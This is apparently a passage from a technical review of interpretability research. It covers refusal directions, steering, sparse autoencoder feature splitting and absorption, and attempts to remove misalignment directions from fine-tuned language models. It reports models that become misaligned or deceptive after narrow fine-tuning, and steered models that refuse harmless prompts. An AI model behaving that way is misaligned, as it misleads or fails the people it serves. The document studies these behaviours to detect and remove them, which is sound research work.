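Refusal rates near 100% can hide differences between directions, so weaker steering is more informative. At a moderate strength, the direction for help with crimes made Gemma refuse 98% of the harmful prompts and 66% of the harmless ones. The direction for requests that treat the model as human needed twice the strength to reach 100% and 66%. The directions therefore differed in how strongly they acted, but they caused nearly the same share of mistaken refusals. A clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, where steering left the rates at 50% and 47%, about where they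 had started.

The directions differed more in the reasons the model gave for refusing. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as human, it cited its own limitations in all 25 of its refusals of harmful requests. When they steered it along the direction for incomplete requests, it treated the request as unclear in 76% of its answers. Asked how to steal money from an old lady, one steered model replied that it had no body and could not interact with the physical world. The effect on style was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where steering along the first direction most often produced ordinary safety refusals.

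Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared this change in wording with the effect of random directions. They asked Gemma about its hidden instructions, which it already declined to reveal, and steered it along the direction for harmful content. Phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random directions, and the model still declined more than 80% of the time. The reverse experiment, steering along the direction for questions about the model, had a smaller effect, raising phrases such as "as an AI" in refusals of harmful requests from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. Each experiment used only ten prompts. The list of safety phrases also included general ones such as "I cannot provide", so part of the larger increase reflects more formulaic refusals.

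### What removal leaves

When Joad and colleagues instead projected out a safety direction, the categories came apart. Refusal nearly disappeared on most of the safety and policy sets, but much of it survived on the other four:

| Requests that | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| treat the model as human | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| are incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| have no definite answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
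| ask for something the model cannot do | 45% | 38% | 28% |

The Gemma column is easiest to interpret because Joad and colleagues chose prompts that Gemma had refused, so every rate in it started at 100%. Llama and Qwen may have refused fewer of the same prompts to begin with. The split is also less clear in Llama, which kept refusing 43% of the prompts in one safety set.

Gemma's results are evidence that safety and non-safety refusals have both shared and separate parts. The non-safety refusals should have disappeared if they depended only on the safety direction, and stayed near 100% if they didn't depend on it at all.

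Khindkar and Povarova found a sharper separation when they set sparse autoencoder latents to zero. Removing the latents associated with questions about the model reduced refusals of those questions from 100% to 35%, while refusals of harmful requests stayed at 95%. But the classifier used to measure refusals looked for typical refusal phrases. An AI judge that read the answers found that most of the lost refusals had become vague deflections, so the model revealed little more than before.

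### A shared core and specific additions

Joad and colleagues attribute the steering and removal results to a core of latents shared by many kinds of refusal, plus latents specific to one or a few kinds. A modified version of the earlier three-dimensional example shows how this could work. An unsafe request is now (1, 1, 0) and an impossible one is (1, 0, 1). The first coordinate is the shared core, and the other two are specific to safety and to the model's abilities. This time, later layers add up all three coordinates, and the model refuses if the total exceeds 0.75. The larger of the two specific coordinates determines the wording of the refusal.

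Steering along either refusal direction raises the total by the same amount. Steering an unsafe request by 2 along the ability direction gives (2.41, 1, 1.41), and the model still refuses but now cites its limitations. Projecting out the safety direction lowers an unsafe request's total to zero, but lowers an impossible request's total only from 2 to 1, which is still enough for a refusal. Real prompts vary around these averages, so some would fall below the threshold, as some did in Gemma.

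Evidence from latents partly supports this account. Joad and colleagues ranked latents by how much more often each fired on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. The top-ranked latents alone reconstructed each category's direction with an average cosine of 0.85 to 0.97. Steering with the average direction of ten such latents again raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, while random latents had much weaker effects. Latents that recurred across categories fired on requests for harmful or prohibited content, among other things, while more specific ones fired on requests for drawings, audio translation or exact predictions.

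The size of the shared core is much less certain. When Joad and colleagues listed the top 1,000 of 16,384 latents for each category, any two lists shared 73% to 98% of their latents, compared with about 6% expected by chance. They also report that more than 870 latents appeared in all eleven lists, but this is impossible because some pairs shared fewer than 800.

The lists may also be too long to show much about refusal. Khindkar and Povarova report that only about 91 latents are active at a time in a Gemma dictionary of the same size. Many entries in a list of 1,000 could therefore be latents that did not respond to the prompts, and a fixed rule for breaking ties would put the same ones in every list. Comparing the much shorter lists used for steering would avoid this problem.

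A latent that appears in several lists may still not represent refusal in general. Given examples from all the datasets, the AI that labelled the latents described one as responding to harmful public messages. Given only requests beyond the model's abilities, it described the same latent as responding to requests for unsupported media.

### Why steering hides the differences

Let f be a score for how strongly the model tends to refuse, and let g be its gradient, the direction in activation space along which f rises fastest. For small changes, the two interventions along a unit direction v have these effects on an activation x:

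steering: Δf ≈ α(g · v)

projection: Δf ≈ −(x · v)(g · v)

The effect of steering along a direction v depends on v only through g · v, where g is the direction that most increases refusal. Two perpendicular directions can each be at 45 degrees to g and raise refusal equally, even if one also contains information about safety and the other about the model's abilities. Equal refusal rates under steering therefore don't show that two directions represent the same thing. The effect of projecting out v also depends on x · v, the amount of v already in the activation x. Removing a safety direction therefore affects unsafe requests more than impossible ones, whose activations contain less of it.

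Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) prove a general version of this point in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Under the same linear approximation, changing a steering vector in ways that don't affect later layers leaves the output unchanged, so infinitely many vectors produce identical behaviour. Their experiments on five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, are less convincing than the proof. In the most striking example, two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 had similar effects, but that could also happen if neither vector changed sentiment much.

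Different refusal vectors also seem to act through the same parts of the network. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) used three methods to obtain steering vectors for refusal. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, they identified the small set of connections that carried most of its effect. These sets overlapped by about 90%, and one vector's connections also carried most of the effect of another. Random sets twice as large carried less than 10% of the effect. All three vectors came from harmful requests, so the experiment does not show whether refusals for other reasons use the same connections.

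Similar behaviour can come from different internal states. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares two directions that turned wrong answers into refusals. The resulting behaviour was indistinguishable, but one direction produced states like those behind the model's own refusals, while the other produced states dominated by the opening words of a refusal.

### Perpendicular and independent directions

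Two directions can have a low cosine and still depend on each other. Suppose an early layer represents refusal along r, and a later layer copies that value to a perpendicular direction v. The cosine between r and v is 0, but projecting out r in the early layer also removes the signal along v.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, therefore propose a stricter test, called representational independence. Two directions u and v pass if projecting out either one leaves the other's representation unchanged at every layer considered:

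cos(x, v) = cos(x without u, v) and cos(x, u) = cos(x without v, u)

Here "x without u" is the model's activation when the researcher projects out u at every layer, so the test includes any indirect effects through later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that influenced refusal and were independent in this sense.

The two category directions in the three-coordinate example would fail this test because both contain the shared core. Their specific parts could pass if no later layer computes one from the other. Applying the test to the specific parts of Joad and colleagues' directions would help show whether the model has separate mechanisms for different kinds of refusal or one mechanism that responds to several kinds of request.

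## Why larger dictionaries split features

Wang and colleagues found ten misalignment latents in GPT-4o, but that number may depend on the size of their dictionary. A much smaller dictionary might have contained two, and a larger one fifty. This is because the training objective for sparse autoencoders often favours several specific latents over one general latent, even when the model itself has a single direction.

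### The cost of two latents

Training a sparse autoencoder minimises the following quantity, averaged over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

Here x is the activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, and zᵢ ≥ 0 is the strength of latent i. The constant λ weights the second term, the sparsity penalty. Every latent's direction has length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

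Suppose a model has a general direction p for deception and a direction c for a context such as medicine, where p and c are perpendicular unit vectors. When the model deceives someone about medicine, its activation is p + c. A dictionary with separate latents for p and c reconstructs this exactly, with each latent at strength 1 and a total penalty of 2λ. A single merged latent with direction (p + c)/√2 also reconstructs it exactly, but at strength √2 its penalty is about 1.41λ, so it gives a lower loss.

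If the model also deceives people about finance, the merged latents for the two contexts are

m₁ = (p + c₁)/√2 and m₂ = (p + c₂)/√2

and their cosine is 0.5, because p is the only part they share. A researcher comparing them would see two deception latents 60 degrees apart, although this model has only one deception direction.

Larger dictionaries split features more because they have room for latents that each merge deception with one context. Suppose there are n contexts, each of which occurs in both honest and deceptive text. One latent for deception and one for each context make n + 1 in total. Merging takes 2n, because each context needs one latent for honest text and another for deceptive text. With ten contexts, that is 11 latents compared with 20. A dictionary of 11 latents cannot merge deception with every context without reconstructing some text badly, but a dictionary of 20 can,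 and it then needs no general deception latent.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument with three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can represent any coloured shape with two active latents, while a dictionary of nine, one for each combination, needs only one active latent. Colour and shape are independent in this example, so features can merge into one latent even if they don't usually occur together.

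Other ways of enforcing sparsity also favor merging two latents into one. Some sparse autoencoders penalize the number of active latents, so merging two lowers the penalty from 2 to 1. Others allow a fixed number of active latents per token, so merging two frees a place for another latent.

### When splitting is optimal

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy. One condition rules out having both a general latent and a specific latent that fires only when the general one does.

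Suppose there are two latents, one general and one specific, and the specific one fires at strength 1 on a share q of texts. Subtracting its average strength, q, and then dividing by the size of the lowest value, also q, gives −1 when the latent is off and (1 − q)/q when it is on. The condition requires the negative of the cosine between the two latents' directions to lie within the range of these values on texts where the general latent is off.

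If the two latents fire independently and q is 10%, the range runs from −1 to 9, which permits any cosine. But if the specific latent fires only alongside the general one, it is always off on these texts, and the range is only −1. The cosine must then be 1, so the two latents would need the same direction. Dorrell's example is "dog" and "labrador", and "deception" and "denying knowledge of a crime" would conflict in the same way. Splitting resolves the conflict by replacing the general latent with specific ones that never fire together.

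Dorrell checked 3,700 latents from a dictionary for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and found no pair that broke the condition on the dictionary's own training data. Some pairs broke it on code and on French and German text. The texts used to train the dictionary therefore partly determine which latents can coexist.

The same theory predicts that splitting continues as dictionaries grow. With enough latents, one optimal solution has a separate latent for every datapoint. Fewer latents are enough if many datapoints lie in the same direction from the dictionary's bias (the constant it adds to every reconstruction). The final number of latents therefore depends on how varied the data are and on λ.

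These results describe an ideal dictionary, which actual training may not reach. Dorrell's conditions are necessary for optimality but not sufficient. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports fitting 200 dictionaries to artificial data with known features. The dictionaries reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered all the features or showed the clean merging that the argument above predicts.

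According to *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), splitting is also unavoidable when reconstruction must be accurate and a feature has more dimensions than the number of latents that may fire together. Suppose a disposition occupies a plane and only one latent may represent it at a time. Keeping the squared error below 1% for every direction in the plane then takes 32 evenly spaced latents, so counting latents would give 32 for a two-dimensional disposition.

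### Splitting without new features

A split might reflect a real distinction in the model, such as one between medical and financial deception. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) showed that splitting can also improve the training objective when there are no further features to find. Its artificial data came from two round clouds of points in a 100-dimensional space, so there were only two true features. According to Shi and colleagues, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined error and penalty than the best dictionary of two latents, for every penalty weight up to about 7.

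Makelov and colleagues saw similar behaviour in GPT-2 small. They studied sentences that mention two names, one of them twice, and looked for latents that represented which name came first. This property has only two values, but the dictionary spread it over at least ten latents. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts that shared no evident meaning, and the sets hardly overlapped. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents have different roles in the model.

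### Absorption

A larger dictionary can also keep a general latent that fails to fire on some cases because a more specific latent fires on them instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

They first produced absorption in artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only together with a general one, the specific feature's latent took on both directions, and the general latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present. In the notation above, the general latent computes p · x − c · x, which is 1 for p alone and 0 for p + c. The specific latent has the direction of p + c and reconstructs that activation by itself. Dorrell regards absorption as a form of splitting in which the general latent fires only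 when none of the specific cases is present.

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues chose a property that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. They used published dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. One latent seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected, and a perfect detector scores 1). But this latent did not fire on the word "short", although the model could identify its first letter. A latent for "short" fired instead.

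The "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's cosine, but it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent normally did, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, and no other latent had a comparable effect. This effect was no longer significant when the researchers first projected the probe direction out of the "short" latent. This is strong evidence that the latent had absorbed the general feature.

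Chanin and colleagues measured splitting and absorption with sparse probing, in which a linear probe may use only k latents:

1. They increased k one latent at a time and counted a split whenever the extra latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. For the letter L, a second latent helped considerably, because one latent covered lowercase and the other uppercase.
2. They looked for words on which none of these latents fired but an ordinary linear probe still identified the letter.
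3. For those words, they estimated the effect of setting each latent to zero. They counted a word as absorbed if one latent had by far the largest effect and its direction had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, and it increased with both dictionary size and sparsity. Shi and colleagues put the highest average rates at about 35% of the words that the ordinary probe identified correctly. They also point out that Chanin's group set the thresholds by hand and did not estimate the method's false positive rate. Chanin and colleagues think their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases in which several latents absorb a feature together.

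The experiments cover only spelling. Absorption could be harder to notice in a latent for deception, because a researcher can list every word that starts with S but not every kind of deception. The texts that activate a deception latent most strongly could all be clear examples of deception even if the latent never fired on false denials.

Common quality scores may not reveal the problem either. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Larger dictionaries generally gave better reconstructions and had latents that were easier to describe in words. But absorption got worse with size in every design, though only slightly in the Matryoshka design.

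### Hedging in small dictionaries

While larger dictionaries split features, a dictionary with too few latents for all the features can blend several correlated features into one latent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging.

For example, suppose 30% of activations are p, 10% are p + c and the rest are zero, and the dictionary has a single latent. If the latent's direction is p, the reconstruction misses c in 10% of activations, and the average squared error is 0.10. The best direction is about 0.96p + 0.29c, which lowers the error to 0.07. That latent represents deception (p) mixed with some medicine (c), and the dictionary has no latent for either feature alone.

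| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Worse in | Larger dictionaries | Smaller dictionaries |
| Part of the objective responsible | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error |
| Relation between features that causes it | One occurs only with the other | Any correlation |
| Effect on the latent | Gaps in when it fires | Other features mixed into it |

To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent should change along the new latent's direction. They compared this change with the change along random directions. Hedging was much greater in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested.

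The Matryoshka design trains small dictionaries nested inside a larger one and requires each to reconstruct the activations on its own. This makes the full dictionary more likely to keep general latents, which reduces absorption. But because the inner dictionaries are small, they are more prone to hedging.

Shi and colleagues add that a blended latent may be accurate, because the model itself may represent two correlated features together. If a small dictionary has one latent for both flattery and deception, reconstruction error alone can't show whether the model or the dictionary combined them.

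### Stitching dictionaries together

If larger dictionaries only split the latents of smaller ones, a small dictionary would contain the same information in a coarser form. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving latents between dictionaries, a method they call stitching. They used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2.

Adding a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one sometimes reduced the reconstruction error, which meant that the latent carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. In other cases the error rose because the smaller dictionary now represented the same thing twice. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so the latents were sorted by cosine similarity. In GPT-2, a latent from the larger dictionary counted as new if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, and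 as a refinement otherwise.

By this rule, 657 (43%) of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary were new compared with the dictionary of 768. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. Shi and colleagues report that adding all the new latents lowered the squared error by about 10%. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a lower share of new latents, about a third, when a dictionary doubles in size.

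The cosine rule can misclassify merged latents. A latent with the direction (p + c)/√2 has a cosine of 0.71 with p, so it only just counts as a refinement. A latent that merges three perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so it would count as new even if the smaller dictionary already had all three. Leask and colleagues checked the threshold against measured changes in error and found that latents below it tended to reduce error, so the rule works on average.

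Some refinements were close to several latents in the smaller dictionary, which suggests that they were combinations. To examine this, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152 latents in a GPT-2 dictionary. The second autoencoder had 2,304 latents of its own, called meta-latents, and used about four meta-latents to reconstruct each original latent. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany and astronomy, among others.

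The meta-latents explained 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. Given only descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size. The larger dictionary had therefore partly recombined features that a smaller one represents separately.

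### The dispute over the correct units

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives the list of features researchers had hoped for, one that is unique, complete and cannot be divided further. Small dictionaries miss information that larger ones contain, and large dictionaries contain latents that are combinations of features. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task.

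The evidence that small dictionaries miss information is strong, because adding latents lowered the error, but the evidence that some latents are combinations of simpler features is weaker. As Shi and colleagues point out, reconstructing directions with the meta-dictionary does not show how the model uses them. A model could have a separate representation of Einstein that happens to overlap with its representations of Germany and science. The meta-latents also left 45% of the variance unexplained.

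Another test is to retrain a dictionary and check whether the same latents recur. Leask and colleagues trained two GPT-2 dictionaries of 3,072 latents from different random seeds, and Shi and colleagues report that 94% of the latents in one had a match in the other. The same objective could produce the same merged latents twice, so this result does not establish that the latents are the model's own units. Shi and colleagues also cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that latents that did not recur still tended to lie in subspaces that did. The subspace may therefore be a more reliable unit than the latent.

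Whether two latents match depends on the measure used. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) proves that two latents can have the same direction but never fire together, or perpendicular directions but always fire together. The merged latents for medical and financial deception have a cosine of 0.5. If no text concerns both subjects, their similarity in firing is 0. A third measure, which compares how the output changes when each latent is set to zero on the same text, is also 0 because at most one of the two latents is active. Yet steering along either latent adds the same amount of p.

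### Harmful latents across dictionary sizes

No systematic study appears to have followed latents for deception, harm or personas across dictionary sizes. The best-known examples of how latents change with dictionary size come from Anthropic's dictionary papers of 2023 and 2024 and concern other subjects. Leask and colleagues describe a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) that split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. They also mention latents for individual chemical elements that appeared only in a larger dictionary.

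In the closest study, *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) looked for toxic-language latents, which fire on profanity and insults, in two Gemma 2 dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They then steered the model away from the most effective latent in each. Steering with the larger dictionary left the text more toxic, by an average of 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap fell to 0.01 when they steered away from the sum of all the toxic-language latents in the larger dictionary.

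We would expect this if features split, because adding merged latents, like averaging directions, strengthens what they share relative to what is specific to each context. But the sum of several vectors is also longer than one vector, so the improvement may partly come from stronger steering. Goyal and colleagues also did not match individual latents between the two dictionaries, so their results do not show which toxic latents split.

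A better study could use *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of dictionaries for Gemma 2 models. It includes a series made for studying splitting, with sizes that double from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents. Researchers could look in the smaller dictionaries for the three strongest misalignment latents that Vetter and colleagues found in Gemma 2, and check whether a single latent there produces all three kinds of answer.

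### What a count of latents measures

In the example with ten contexts, a dictionary of 11 latents has one deception latent and a dictionary of 20 has ten, though both are trained on the same model. The number of deception latents therefore cannot show by itself how many deception directions the model has. Shi and colleagues describe an extreme case from Braun and colleagues (2024), in which one dictionary had 593 latents for a single direction that had no effect on the model's output after the first token. A dictionary trained to preserve the model's output had only two latents for it. A low count can also mislead, because hedging can merge two dispositions into one latent.

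The number of features does not always keep growing with dictionary size. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports tests on a small network for which the researchers knew how many features were meaningful. The number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough. It kept rising with a weak penalty, and the features disappeared with a very strong one. Dorrell's theory offers an explanation for the levelling off, which may seem odd because the penalty also favours merging. Under this theory, another latent cannot improve the objective once every reconstruction error is smaller than λ.

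The same study recommends comparing counts between networks only when the dictionary settings are identical. Wang and colleagues largely met this condition by using one dictionary for all their models. So the differences they found in how strongly each model activates the ten latents are evidence about the models, even though the number ten depends partly on the dictionary.

The directions of the latents can provide more evidence than their number. If ten latents were one deception direction merged with ten perpendicular contexts, each would have a cosine of 0.74 with the average of all ten, and the average would have a cosine of 0.95 with the deception direction. If the ten were all perpendicular to each other, each would have a cosine of 0.32 with the average. The ten GPT-4o latents are partially similar, which fits one disposition in several contexts but also several related dispositions.

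The experiment on the word "short" suggests a way to tell these apart. Researchers could project the average direction out of each harmful latent and steer with the remainder. If the remainders changed only the subject or style of the answers, the latents would be versions of one disposition. If they still caused different kinds of harm, the model would have more than one harmful direction, regardless of dictionary size.

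## What removing directions or latents achieves

A developer can remove a harmful direction by projecting it out, or a harmful latent by setting it to zero. The two methods affect different texts, and both can leave part of a disposition in place if the developer has found only some of its forms. In experiments on emergent misalignment, the outcome also depended on whether the removal happened during or after training.

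### Zeroing a latent and projecting out its direction

Zeroing a latent with unit direction d and strength z changes the activation x to x − zd. Projecting out d instead subtracts (x · d)d, the full component of x along d, on every input. Zeroing has no effect when z is 0, and the encoder, which computes z, can set it to 0 even when x has a large component along d.

This happens with absorption. In the earlier example, p is a deception direction, c is a perpendicular direction for medicine, and the general latent does not fire on medical deception because a merged latent fires instead. Let w be an unrelated property.

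| Text | Activation | After zeroing the general latent | After projecting out p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception with no particular subject | p | 0 | 0 |
| Deception about medicine | p + c | p + c | c |
| Honest text that overlaps with p | 0.3p + w | 0.3p + w | w |

Zeroing the general latent misses medical deception completely. Projection catches it but also alters honest text.

Changing the dictionary's sparsity mostly trades missed cases for false positives. In their spelling experiments, Chanin and colleagues found that dictionaries with few active latents per token tended to have first-letter latents that were seldom wrong but missed many words. In dictionaries with many active latents, the first-letter latents tended to miss fewer words but fire on more wrong ones. If harmful latents behave the same way, zeroing them would either leave much of the disposition in place or damage unrelated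 text.

### How much of a shared part survives projection

Suppose a developer knows k directions for a disposition, each from a different context, and every pair has the cosine ρ because all of them share a common part. Each direction is then

rᵢ = √ρ s + √(1 − ρ) cᵢ

where s is the common direction, cᵢ belongs to one context, and all these vectors are perpendicular and of length one. In a context the developer has never tested, the disposition appears as s + c′, where c′ is perpendicular to all the others. Projecting out all k known directions removes the part of s that lies in their span. By symmetry, that part points along the average of the known directions. If u is the unit vector along the average, then

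(s · u)² = kρ / (1 − ρ + kρ)

and the share of the common part that survives in the unseen case is

1 − (s · u)² = (1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ + kρ)

| Pairwise cosine ρ | 1 direction removed | 4 removed | 16 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 69% | 36% |

Removing 9 directions reduces the surviving share to 10% when ρ = 0.5, but when ρ = 0.1 it takes 81. Weckauff and colleagues found cosines of about 0.73 between medical, financial and sports advice, so three projections would leave 11%. Drake and Eberstadt's whitened cosines average only 0.11, so projecting out all four of their directions in the whitened space would leave about two-thirds of any common part in a fifth dataset.

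Removing more dimensions does not help with the unseen case. Only u overlaps with s, so projecting out u alone leaves exactly as much of the common part as projecting out all k directions. The other k − 1 dimensions matter only for the contexts the developer already knows. Someone worried about untested forms of deception should therefore collect many directions but remove only their average, which does less damage to everything else.

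Some damage remains even then. With one known direction, from medicine, and ρ = 0.5, projection turns s + c′ into ½s − ½c₁ + c′. If the new context is law, the representation of the legal text now has a negative medicine component, −½c₁.

Zeroing k known latents does not have this gradual effect. If a different latent carries the disposition in the new context and the known latents are inactive there, zeroing any number of them leaves the common part intact. Whether the developer removes directions or latents, behaviour may not change in proportion to how much of the common part remains. If the model gives harmful answers only when the common part exceeds some threshold, halving it could stop all of those answers or none.

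### Whether an ablation carries over to another dictionary

If a harmful latent belongs to the model and not just to one dictionary, a second dictionary trained from another random seed should contain a latent whose removal has the same effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on two image models, Meta's DINOv2 and Google's SigLIP. Li trained five dictionaries for each combination of model, layer and dictionary size, and paired the latents of any two dictionaries so that their directions agreed as closely as possible. Li then zeroed a latent, separately zeroed its partner, and compared the changes in the model's final output. The ablation counted as carrying over if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

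The ablation carried over for 12% of pairs at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary of 3,072 latents. None carried over to dictionaries with random directions, or when Li shuffled the partners. So the dictionaries do agree, but far from completely. In the same order, only 8%, 33% and 57% of the sampled latents had ablations that carried over to all four other dictionaries.

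The share seems to depend on dictionary size. At layer 11 of DINOv2, it was 70% with 3,072 latents and 41% with 6,144. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result fits the argument that larger dictionaries can divide up the same activations in more ways.

Latents with similar directions can still fail the test because they fire on different inputs. At the layer where the researcher zeroes the latents, the squared difference between their contributions, relative to the first, is

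1 + r² − 2rcf

where c is the cosine between the directions, f is the cosine between the two latents' firing strengths across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With r = 1, a pair with c = 0.95 and f = 0.9 scores 0.29 and misses Li's limit of 0.25. This simple calculation predicted the outcome at the model's output for about 99% of pairs.

Few of the failures seem to occur because one latent in the first dictionary was split into several in the second. If splitting were the cause, zeroing the right group of latents should reproduce the effect. Li tried groups of up to eight, which raised the number of successes in the best setting only from 1,790 to 1,795 out of 2,560. A weighted sum of every latent in the second dictionary raised the number to 1,852.

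Nobody appears to have run this test on harmful latents in a language model. Until someone does, it is safest to assume that a list of latents to zero applies only to the dictionary it came from.

### Removal from a finished model

Removing a direction while a misaligned model generates text usually repairs the model only partly. Drake and Eberstadt projected the misalignment direction out of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. In the layers where this worked best, it reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing random directions, or the direction found in a model trained on insecure code, made no difference.

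Projecting the direction out at every layer lowered the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent. Later layers may therefore restore some of what a projection in a few layers removes. Given the loss of coherence, the rate may instead have fallen simply because the model was less able to write anything, including harmful advice.

Nadaf found a smaller effect in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Projecting out the reckless-speaker subspace at generation time removed 36% of the misalignment, with a 95% interval from 17% to 52%. Adding the subspace to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. The subspace can therefore produce misalignment on its own, but a fine-tuned model may also express misalignment in other ways.

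Steering towards good behaviour gives mixed results too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an experiment on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Two ways of steering it with the original model's honesty direction lowered misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2% and 20.8%. They also raised its score on a separate honesty test from 46% to 79% and 75%, compared with 56% for the original model. The steered model was therefore more honest than the original on this test but still misaligned in more than a fifth of its answers, which suggests that dishonesty and general misalignment are not one disposition. Steering with the assistant latent in GPT-4o brought misalignment below 1%, so the choice of direction matters a great deal.

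More training can also reduce misalignment. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) compares it with steering in an agent that works with images and text. Fine-tuning on harmless answers lowered the agent's average misalignment score from 70.7 to 40.8, a larger drop than steering produced, though much of the misalignment remained.

A developer releasing a model's weights would prefer to edit those weights permanently, because anyone running the model could switch steering off. Nadaf tried three such edits, and all failed:

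- One tried to separate the misaligned disposition from the ability to portray a bad character and to remove only the disposition. The ability to portray the character fell more.
- One subtracted the persona component from the weight changes of three published misaligned models. This component made up only 0.3% of the total change, and misalignment did not fall.
- One projected the subspace out of the matrices that write to the residual stream. Steering brought misalignment back at the same strength as in the unedited model, and about 97% of the newly extracted subspace lay inside the one Nadaf had cleared.

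All three edits probably failed because they targeted the weights that correspond most directly to the activation subspace, while fine-tuning had made most of its changes elsewhere. Editing a better choice of weights might still work. Nadaf also judged the edits by the log-probabilities of fixed answers rather than by answers the edited models wrote themselves.

Any such edit would probably need a high rank. Drake and Eberstadt kept only the largest components of the weight change in their medical model and measured how much misalignment came back. Misalignment rose steadily as they kept more components and approached the full rate only near 256. One direction in activation space can thus depend on a weight change spread over hundreds of dimensions.

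### Removal during training

Removal worked better when it happened during the harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf projected the reckless-speaker subspace out of the activations at every step while training a model on bad advice. The misalignment rate was 0.0%, compared with 27.7% without the projection and 27.5% with a random subspace of the same rank. The subspace overlapped with the direction for acting as an assistant (cosine 0.57), but removing that overlap first did not change the result.

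The projection also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on, and the score for this narrow behaviour fell from 0.90 to 0.00. Nadaf measured both outcomes with the same alignment judge, so anything that makes all the answers look aligned would lower both. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the projection removed a misaligned disposition or stopped the model from representing a bad adviser at all.

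Two related experiments kept more of the trained behaviour. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025), Helena Casademunt and colleagues used principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder to find directions for unwanted concepts. They projected these out during fine-tuning, then tested the model with the projection switched off. According to Drake and Eberstadt, this cut misalignment from training on insecure code roughly tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Nadaf notes a practical drawback, which is that finding the directions requires completing a misaligned fine-tune first.

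Drake and Eberstadt tried the same approach with a single direction, computed from a model's misaligned and aligned answers. Projecting out this direction in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, while projecting out a random direction reduced them to 4.4%. The model still wrote insecure code about as often in both cases (8.0% and 10.4%, respectively). The smaller reduction may mean that one direction covers less than several, but the models and methods also differed, and Drake and Eberstadt ran each condition only once.

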